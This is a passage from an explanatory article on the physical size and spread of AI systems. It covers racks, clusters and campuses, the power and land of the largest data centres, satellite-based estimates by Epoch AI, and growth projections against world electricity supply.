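# The physical size and spatial spread of future AI systems

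## What does it mean to ask how big an AI system is?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, but it runs on equipment that takes up space, draws electricity and gives off heat. The systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants are mostly large language models, which produce text by doing arithmetic with billions or trillions of stored numbers, known as parameters or weights. Companies run these models in data centres, the largest of which now draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces. The growth of data centres raises the questions of whether future systems will need more room as they become more capable, and whether their parts can be far apart and still work together.

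An AI system's size and spread both depend on what "system" means. People use "an AI" to mean a file, a program running on a handful of chips, or a company's whole stock of computing hardware. The hardware stock can draw a hundred thousand times as much power as the handful of chips.

### The hardware, from chip to fleet

Engineers measure AI computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training computes a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them using a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10²⁶ FLOP and a chatbot's reply at roughly 10¹⁴, so the training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

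An accelerator is a chip specialised for this arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A rack is a cabinet of accelerators wired so closely that they act almost as one machine. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard rack as a little over two metres tall, with a cross-section of about half a square metre and 72 GPUs inside. A cluster is a set of racks that share one network and work on one job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes how a single cluster can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs in the company's Fairwater data centres.

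A campus is a site with one or more data-centre buildings and their power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI sets no strict limit on the distance between buildings, but uses ten kilometres as a rule of thumb. It counts them as one site whether or not a network connects them. A fleet is all the data centres that one company uses, wherever they are.

Each link between these parts has a latency, which is the delay before a signal from one part reaches another, and a bandwidth, which is the amount of data the link carries per second. Microsoft's network connects GPUs at 800 gigabits per second, so sending a terabyte takes ten seconds. If bandwidth stayed the same, stretching the link to 1,000 kilometres would add only about five thousandths of a second. But bandwidth usually falls with distance, starting with the links that leave the rack. NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, lists 216 terabytes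 per second for the links among the GPUs in its Vera Rubin rack and 32.4 terabytes per second for the rack's connections to everything outside.

### Five things that "an AI" can mean

At its smallest, an AI is a file of stored weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Some models use less than a byte per parameter. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, has 2.78 trillion parameters in a file of 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026). That is about four and a half bits per parameter.

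A model file becomes a running copy when accelerators load it into memory and can compute with it. AMD's engineers ran one copy of Kimi K3 on eight GPUs and estimated that the weights, plus the working data for a text of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), would fill 71 per cent of the memory. Kimi K3 uses only about 103 billion of its parameters for any one token, but different tokens need different parameters, so all of them must stay loaded. The minimum size of a running copy therefore depends more on memory than on arithmetic. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold about twenty copies of the one-terabyte model, though working data would take part of that space.

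A training run can be far larger, and how large depends on the amount of computation and the deadline:

racks needed = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per rack × fraction of peak speed achieved × seconds available)

NVIDIA gives the Vera Rubin rack a peak of 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in the eight-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 per cent of that peak, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 77 racks to finish in 30 days, and those would fit in one hall. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would need around 1,900 racks to finish in the same time. At NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, those racks would draw about 340 megawatts, which is the scale of a campus.

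The formula does not include the number of parameters. Parameter count affects the total FLOP, but so does the amount of training data, so two models that take up the same disk space can need very different amounts of hardware to train. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* describes a model with 675 billion parameters trained on 3,000 GPUs, enough to fill about 42 racks of 72 GPUs each. Microsoft reports that training jobs for models with trillions of parameters are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Microsoft sells the network that links its sites, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic above makes it plausible.

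"An AI" can also mean all the copies of a model running at once, but how to count them is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla (2025), starts from an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could perform 10²⁵ FLOP a day. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is enough for roughly 100,000 digital workers, each with the computing power of a brain. For the same hardware, the paper's own method gave a number about 500 times as large, though only for the narrow set of tasks that models could do at the time.

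A copy of a model also does not correspond to a single conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) points out that one GPU can process several conversations at once, while successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California. The philosopher David Chalmers concludes that a user talks to a "virtual" entity tied to the conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Whether something this spread out could be one mind is a separate question from how much space it takes up.

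In the largest sense, an AI system is the whole fleet that runs all these copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* shows OpenAI's fleet growing from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI divides this capacity between research, training and serving about a billion users, so the fleet's size is not the size of any one model.

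One campus can hold more than one AI system. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns the chips at Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) also lists Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor as users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX, the parent company, told investors that it was training its next model at the site while selling capacity there to Anthropic.

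### Why size follows from power

A chip moves nothing and stores almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity it draws becomes heat. Microsoft's racks draw about 140 kilowatts each. Using Epoch AI's cabinet dimensions, that is a power density of more than 100 kilowatts of heat per cubic metre.

A fluid has to carry this heat away, at a rate equal to its mass flow times its specific heat times its temperature rise. If the fluid warms by 10 °C, a 140-kilowatt rack needs about 3.3 litres of water every second, or nearly 12 cubic metres of air. That is why AI data centres pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, while fans and air conditioning are enough for ordinary data centres, at around 10 kilowatts per rack.

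The liquid only moves the heat out of the room. Chillers or cooling towers outside then have to release it into the air, and they need open space to do so. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI counts seven cooling towers at one building of a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, to remove about 210 megawatts of heat. Epoch AI also uses satellite images of such equipment to estimate a site's IT power, which is the electrical power available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and losses. It expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

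A whole facility draws 20 to 50 per cent more power than its IT equipment, which includes ordinary processors, memory, storage and network switches as well as accelerators. On Epoch AI's standard ratios, the accelerators use between 41 and 48 per cent of a site's peak power, which agrees with Ostrovsky's "less than half".

The racks take up a tiny part of the site. Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, has about 824 megawatts of IT power on 3.5 square kilometres. Fewer than 6,000 racks of 140 kilowatts each would use that much power. Standing side by side with no aisles, they would cover about 3,000 square metres, less than a thousandth of the land. The rest of the site includes cooling equipment, buildings, gas turbines, electrical substations, roads and empty ground.

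### Four ways to measure size

Land area, volume and power are all relevant to how much room a system needs. The time light takes to cross the system affects how far apart its parts can be.

Planners and neighbours care about land area, and anyone with a satellite image can check it. But it is a poor guide to the size of the computer, since a developer may buy more land than it needs or put a power station on the plot.

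Volume is a useful measure of an AI system's size when heat or cable length matters. Microsoft built Fairwater with two storeys because placing racks above one another as well as side by side shortens the cables. The benefit grows with scale. If a cluster on one floor grows to a hundred times as many racks at the same spacing, its longest cable becomes about ten times as long, but in a cube it would become less than five times as long. However, heat from the centre of a cube has further to travel to get out.

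Power is the most useful single measure for comparing sites today, because it determines the cooling, much of the cost and often the location. But a site with more power can have less computing capacity. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimates, because the two sites use different chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Those rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the record-holding sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

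Light-crossing time expresses distance as a delay. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. For several distances, the table gives the delay and the number of operations one NVIDIA Rubin GPU could complete in that time at its peak eight-bit training speed.

| Distance | One-way delay in fibre | Operations by one GPU meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
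| 2 metres (height of a rack) | 10 nanoseconds | 1.8 × 10⁸ |
| 2 kilometres (across a campus) | 10 microseconds | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 2,500 kilometres (Texas to New York) | 12.5 milliseconds | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 kilometres (Texas to Tokyo) | 50 milliseconds | 8.8 × 10¹⁴ |

In the 12.5 milliseconds a signal takes to travel from Texas to New York, a single GPU could in principle do the arithmetic for two chatbot replies. Whether that delay matters depends on how often the parts of the system need to exchange results. A person waiting about ten seconds for a model to write a 1,000-word answer will not notice it. The delay matters far more for tightly coupled parts, which must exchange results at almost every step and may sit idle until the results arrive. Loosely coupled parts exchange results rarely, so they can be much further apart before the waiting slows them down.

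## How large are the biggest AI data centres today?

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre on public record. Epoch AI's latest ranking, from late November 2026, puts its IT power at 1,246 megawatts. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946. The table lists the five largest sites, with their computing capacity in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100, an accelerator from 2022 that performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second.

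| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

IT power is a capacity, and average use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of it because some machines are idle or under maintenance. Cooling and electrical losses add 20 to 50 per cent to that use, so a site's average consumption is between 0.7 and 1.2 times its IT power. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, and Colossus 2 probably uses more.

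### Measuring a site from outside

Companies rarely publish full details of their sites, so Epoch AI builds its estimates from satellite images, permits, news reports and company statements. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county. They found a large patch of freshly cleared ground and recognised the same design as Amazon's buildings in Indiana. Cooling units outside the walls or on the roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

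The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the power, because a building cannot run more computers than it can cool. The researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, based on features visible from above such as the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

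The overhead is a number slightly above one, which allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. A unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the errors were smaller, with predictions between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This test is not fully independent, because the researchers had already adjusted their model using the same figures.

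A chip count gives a more reliable answer, but companies disclose one less often. The calculation is:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

SpaceX reported in a filing for investors that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 processors drawing 210 megawatts. Multiplying by 1.14 to include IT equipment outside the AI servers gives 239 megawatts of IT power. A satellite image taken a month before that cluster started up showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. By June 2026 the site was four times as large, and Epoch AI had three similar estimates of its power: 946 megawatts based on the filing's chip figures, about 900 based on what the gas turbines could support, and about 850 based on the visible cooling.

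Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power per building at Stargate Abilene, including cooling and losses. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147. Eight such buildings would need about 1,180 megawatts, which is consistent with 824 megawatts of IT power plus an overhead of roughly 40 per cent.

The method can give badly wrong estimates if researchers misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

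New Carlisle is harder to check than Colossus 2, because Amazon cools its buildings with air and has no cooling plant outside. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on permits, chip efficiency and press reports, and assumes that a building usually starts operating about five months after its roof is finished. The one good check on the result is a statement in October 2025 by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That number fits the seven buildings, totalling 398 megawatts, that Epoch AI had already marked as operating. The campus now has 18 buildings in operation, though the start date of the latest two is an estimate.

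If Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values four times out of five, the likely range is 890 to 1,740 megawatts for Colossus 2 and 740 to 1,450 for New Carlisle. These ranges overlap so much that it is uncertain which of the top two sites is larger. That the largest sites today have around a gigawatt of IT power each is much more certain.

### How much land they cover

Epoch AI measured land area by tracing the edges of cleared ground on free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites and checking the results against public reports. Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, covers 0.39 square kilometres. Abilene covers 3.5 square kilometres, about the size of Central Park in New York. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, still under construction, covers 11 square kilometres. New Carlisle covers 1,200 acres (about 4.9 square kilometres), according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's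 $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025).

Abilene's eight main buildings cover about 45,000 square metres each, or 0.36 square kilometres in total, which is a tenth of the campus. The racks need very little of that space, and the rest holds aisles, pumps, pipes and electrical equipment.

Rows of air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans, stand beside the buildings and pull outdoor air over coils to carry the heat away. The campus also has substations, which step the grid's high voltage down, and a gas-fired power plant. Other sites have batteries or long rows of diesel generators for power cuts. One data centre in Amazon's Project Rainier, the programme that includes New Carlisle, has plans for 238 of these generators, according to Epoch AI. Developers also clear land for later buildings. At New Carlisle, they had cleared the ground for 14 more before any foundations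 were visible there.

Land is also a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. A developer who has found a gigawatt of electricity in the countryside therefore has little reason to pack the site tightly.

Colossus 1 is much denser. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts its IT power at 340 megawatts, or about 870 watts per square metre of land, compared with 235 at Abilene and about 210 at New Carlisle. xAI built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux factory, which takes up nearly a fifth of the site. The site also needs less room for power generation than one that makes all its own electricity. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 300 megawatts of grid power there and about 198 megawatts of generating capacity.

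By comparison, Seattle uses about a gigawatt of electricity on average across about 217 square kilometres of land, or less than 5 watts per square metre. Abilene's power per square metre is about 50 times as high. Sunlight delivers roughly 200 watts per square metre to the ground in that part of Texas, averaged over day and night, and ordinary solar panels turn about a fifth of it into electricity. Panels covering the whole campus would supply only about a fifth of the power it needs. The rest would have to come from gas wells, wind farms or power stations elsewhere.

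The land figures omit most of this supporting land. Epoch AI counted substations next to a site but excluded power plants further away. This exclusion makes a large difference at Colossus 2, where the gas turbines stand across the state border in Mississippi. Cleanview puts the generating capacity for Colossus 2 at about 1.3 gigawatts, as much as a large power station. The areas of two campuses are comparable only if both figures include the power plant or both exclude it.

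### Horinger, and what satellites can detect

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, using satellite images and public documents. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone has few cooling towers, so its buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

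The researchers also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured "ghosts" around them. A satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces. From evidence like this, Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were operating and that the fourth would probably start by December 2026.

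Racks in the area are reportedly only about 76 per cent full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adjusts for this and puts the three working buildings at 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye estimate that the buildings contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity in early November, and is about 5.5 per cent after its latest expansion.

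Horinger, however, has nearly 14 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power. Its chips do less computing per watt, so a site like Horinger would need about 3.1 gigawatts to match Colossus 2's computing capacity. US export controls help explain the difference. Cottier and Bye write that the controls have left Huawei's chips behind NVIDIA's in both performance and efficiency. A country with less efficient chips may therefore build physically larger data centres and still have less computing capacity.

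The type of chip is harder to establish from outside than the power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a 6 November revision to the estimates for another Huawei campus, at Wuhu in eastern China. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the campus's computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents after changing its view of which chips were inside, but its estimate of the power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts.

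Large sites are hard to hide, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes that chillers stand outdoors and are too big to conceal. Even low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear the land. In the United States, backup generators normally require an air-quality permit, and local governments often put the documents online. Thousands of people also know about each project. Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. For these reasons, Epoch AI considers the Manhattan Project, the secret American atomic bomb programme, a poor comparison for AI development.

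Smaller sites and sites with unusual cooling are easier to miss. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. In China, operators often put substations inside ordinary rectangular buildings. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the missing capacity is probably in smaller or older data centres, which the database mostly leaves out by design. An unnoticed gigawatt campus is therefore unlikely, but a company or government could still spread the same capacity over many small sites without attracting much attention.

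### Where the fleets are

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. With cooling and other overheads, they could draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. The average site has about 160 megawatts of IT power, so campuses like Abilene are unusually large. The five largest sites account for 28 per cent of the total.

Most of the sites are in the United States. Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Developers look for places where they can get a lot of power quickly, and Texas has abundant natural gas and relatively light regulation. Being near users matters less, because users would not notice the extra delay. The sites abroad include several in northern and eastern China and two in Malaysia.

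The database's global coverage is incomplete because its researchers started with the United States and are still adding sites elsewhere. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts data centres of every kind, including those that do no AI work. It puts capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15 gigawatts, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14, and Latin America has about 2. The United States therefore has about half the total. The Chinese figure is less certain because other published estimates of it differ by a factor of 15.

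A single AI company may use many of these sites. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the only listed user of both New Carlisle and Colossus 1, which are about 800 kilometres apart. It also uses part of Colossus 2. At the end of October 2026, the Anthropic Lake Mariner site grew from 42 to 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists Anthropic as a possible user of another 284 megawatts in Mississippi. Together, these sites use Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

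Project Rainier spans three states. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million of the project's Trainium2 chips. Amazon put the number in Indiana that month at about 500,000, so roughly half of the chips must have been elsewhere. Answering users from several sites is fairly easy, because a copy of the model in Indiana can answer one user without exchanging anything with a copy in Tennessee.

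OpenAI's capacity is also spread across many places. Stargate, its building programme with Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, has seven locations in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Only Abilene was in operation in April 2026. But OpenAI's total capacity had reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, more than Abilene can draw now, so the company must depend heavily on other data centres. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a second Stargate campus under construction 20 kilometres from Abilene. Epoch AI counts it as a separate data centre, although a company could link two sites that close together and use them for the same job.

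### One campus, many jobs

The size of a campus is also a poor guide to the size of any one job running there. Operators can divide a site between customers, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2, or run many jobs at once for one customer.

Campuses also grow in stages. At New Carlisle, seven buildings were running by June 2025, 11 by December, 16 by March 2026 and 18 by October. The owner can start using each group of buildings as soon as it is ready. SpaceX's filing describes a first cluster of 110,000 processors at Colossus 2, then a second of the same size, and then at least 220,000 more processors. The word "cluster" suggests that SpaceX treats at least the first two as separate machines, though it could still connect them for a large job.

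Some training runs do fill most of a site. In February 2025, when Colossus 1 had about 200,000 GPUs, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them. But the largest sites are now several times larger. A 30-day training run with five times the computation of Grok 4's would need about 340 megawatts, based on the earlier estimate for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks. That would have taken up all of Colossus 1, but it is about two-fifths of Abilene's IT power and just over a quarter of Colossus 2's.

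## How much larger could computing on Earth become?

The largest AI data centres will roughly double in power by 2028 if developers finish the projects they have started. Epoch AI projects that the five sites below will have a combined 9.1 gigawatts of IT power, compared with 4.4 gigawatts at the five largest sites today. The list includes only sites where construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely.

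| Site | Users | Projected IT power (megawatts) | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft, OpenAI | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,531 | 2027 |

At full size, Fairwater Wisconsin would have about 1.8 times the 1,246 megawatts that Colossus 2 had in late November 2026.

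### Announced campuses

Companies have announced much larger campuses than these. OpenAI has agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts of IT power at PORTS-Pike, a campus on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). SoftBank's SB Energy will build and own the campus. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, mostly using the local utility's existing power equipment. The other nine-tenths, due by 2032, need new power generation and transmission lines, permits, environmental reviews and financing. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, puts the cost of the power plant at $33 billion and of the lines at $4.2 billion.

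Other announcements are harder to compare, because some give total power including cooling and others give only a sum of money. *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center Into A $50 Billion Megaproject* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Hyperion as a 5-gigawatt site, three times the figure in the table. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* reports a proposal for a 10-gigawatt site in Texas. The proposal goes up for approval in December 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a finished site of that size would cost several hundred billion dollars, so the $24 billion in the headline can cover only part of it.

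A data center campus planned for federal land at Paducah, Kentucky, would cost $100 billion, according to Tamborrino (2026), *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*. No capacity figure is public, but that sum would pay for about 2.6 gigawatts if it includes the servers, or about 8 gigawatts if it covers only the buildings, cooling and power equipment.

Outside the United States, Epoch AI lists a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where work has started on the first gigawatt, and a proposal for up to 3 gigawatts in South Korea.

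Many announced projects will not be built. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, used satellites to track planned gas-fired power projects at American data centres. Only about a fifth had started clearing land or building, according to its paper *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

### How fast the largest site is growing

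Since mid-2024, IT power at the largest site has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, by a factor of 3.3 a year in a separate Epoch AI analysis. The difference comes from better chips:

growth in computing = growth in power × growth in computing per watt

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40 per cent a year. Multiplying the 2.3-fold growth in power by 1.4 gives 3.2, close to the measured 3.3-fold growth in computing capacity. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year, so computing per watt rose by about a third annually. However, Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing capacity from their power and the expected efficiency of their chips. The growth rates for power and computing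 are therefore not independent, and some of their agreement comes from the method.

Both rates are also uncertain. The power trend is based on only six records, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. To test the effect of measurement errors, Epoch AI randomly changed the dates and power figures 10,000 times and recalculated the trend each time. In nine out of ten trials, power grew between 1.5-fold and 2.9-fold a year. A similar test for computing capacity gave a range of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

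The sites due by 2028 suggest that growth in power will slow. If the power of the largest site kept growing 2.3-fold a year, it would reach about 4.5 gigawatts in May 2028, twice what Epoch AI expects at Fairwater Wisconsin. A trend fitted to the sites expected to be the largest of their time grows only 1.5-fold a year, doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five forecasts. Developers could also still add sites. Epoch AI finds that large campuses reach a gigawatt 1 to 3.6 years after construction starts, so a fast project that starts in early 2027 could be among the largest in 2028.

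Computing capacity could keep growing on trend even if power does not. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. That is about 2,200 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,200 at Colossus 2 today, so the projection depends on Meta installing chips that are almost twice as efficient as those at Colossus 2.

Even the Ohio campus fits the slower growth rate for power. Starting from Colossus 2's current size, a site would reach 8 gigawatts in mid-2031 if power grew 1.5-fold a year, or in early 2029 if it grew 2.3-fold. OpenAI expects construction in Ohio to last until 2032. In 2025, when power was doubling each year, Epoch AI extrapolated that the largest AI supercomputer would use 9 gigawatts in 2030.

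The largest site's 2.3-fold annual growth cannot last long. Electricity use by all data centres grew by 17 per cent in 2025. If both rates continued, one site would use as much power as all the world's data centres combined by about the end of 2032. The largest site has been able to grow this fast because AI data centres started as a small part of the industry. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, the capacity of advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, or about 2.1-fold a year. As AI data centres become a larger share of the industry, their growth rate and the industry's have to converge.

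### How much power is there to use?

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, by the IEA's estimate. Dividing by the number of hours in a year gives their average power:

485 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours = 0.055 terawatts, or 55 gigawatts

The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts and about 3 per cent of world demand. The agency gave a similar warning in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

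World electricity use sets a much higher level. According to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity consumption. That implies the world used about 27,700 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.2 terawatts. Power stations generate somewhat more, roughly 3.5 terawatts, because they use some electricity themselves and power lines lose some.

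Sunlight provides far more energy than people now use. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres, and each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts above the atmosphere:

π × (6.371 × 10⁶ metres)² × 1,361 watts per square metre ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 170,000 terawatts

The table shows how many years data centres would take to reach each level, starting from 2025, at two growth rates. The first is the 17 per cent growth in electricity use at all data centres in 2025, when world electricity demand grew 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The second is the 50 per cent growth at AI-focused data centres that year. The number of years is the logarithm of the multiple divided by the logarithm of one plus the growth rate.

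| Level | Average power | Multiple of 2025 use | Years at 17% a year | Years at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA projection for 2030 | 108 gigawatts | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| World electricity generation today | 3.5 terawatts | 63 | 26 | 10 |
| Solar farms on 1% of the world's land | 30 terawatts | 540 | 40 | 16 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 170,000 terawatts | 3.1 million | 95 | 37 |

These times are calculated from an assumed growth rate and are not forecasts. Small changes in the rate alter them greatly. Data centres' electricity use grew by 12 per cent a year in the five years to 2024. At that rate, it would take 37 years to reach the world's current electricity generation, rather than 26. The IEA's projection for 2030 implies growth of about 14 per cent a year.

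Fast growth is also easier while data centres are a small part of the electricity system. In 2025 they added about 70 terawatt-hours of demand, around a twelfth of the growth in world electricity use. If they kept growing by 17 per cent a year, by about 2040 they would need as much new electricity each year as the world added in 2025. After that, they could keep growing at that rate only if the world built power stations much faster or other users gave up electricity.

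The electricity supply is growing, but comparatively slowly. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* describes a forecast that world electricity use will nearly double by 2050. If data centres reached 3.5 terawatts around then, they would use about half of all electricity.

No industry on the Earth's surface could reach the highest level, because clouds, air and ground reflect about 30 per cent of sunlight back into space, and crops, forests and the climate depend on much of the rest. Exponential growth would also have to stop abruptly. At 17 per cent growth a year, data centres would go from using half the sunlight to using all of it in about four and a half years.

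The table measures power rather than computing. If efficiency keeps improving by 40 per cent a year, operators could replace old chips with new ones and get more computing from the same amount of electricity.

### How much land does the energy need?

The land that supplies a data centre's power can be much larger than the data centre. Solar panels in Texas supply about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so an average gigawatt needs:

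1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 40 watts per square metre = 25 square kilometres of panels

Solar farms leave gaps between rows so that panels do not shade one another and vehicles can get through. Panels typically cover a third to a half of the ground, so the farm would take up 50 to 75 square kilometres. For comparison, Manhattan covers about 59. The site would also need batteries for the night and more panels for cloudy weeks and winter.

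At Abilene's density of 235 watts of IT power per square metre, a gigawatt campus would cover about 4.3 square kilometres, and the solar farm powering it would be 12 to 18 times as large. The Abu Dhabi campus is planned to have 5 gigawatts on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), or about 190 watts per square metre. With Texas sunlight, supplying 5 gigawatts would take 250 to 375 square kilometres of solar farms.

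The difference between the floor space AI servers occupy and the land needed to power them is likely to grow. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. Denser servers take up less floor space for the same power, but generating that power takes just as much land.

A one-gigawatt gas-fired power station takes up well under a square kilometre, not counting the wells and pipelines that supply it, which is one reason developers can build gas plants next to their computers. Solar power would more often have to come from elsewhere through transmission lines.

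For the world as a whole, building and connecting enough solar panels would be a much bigger problem than finding land for them. Generating 3.5 terawatts from solar farms would take 175,000 to 260,000 square kilometres, about the area of the United Kingdom and less than 0.2 per cent of the world's land. The table's figure of 30 terawatts comes from the same calculation, assuming solar farms cover 1 per cent of the world's land and panels cover half of each farm.

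### What slows construction

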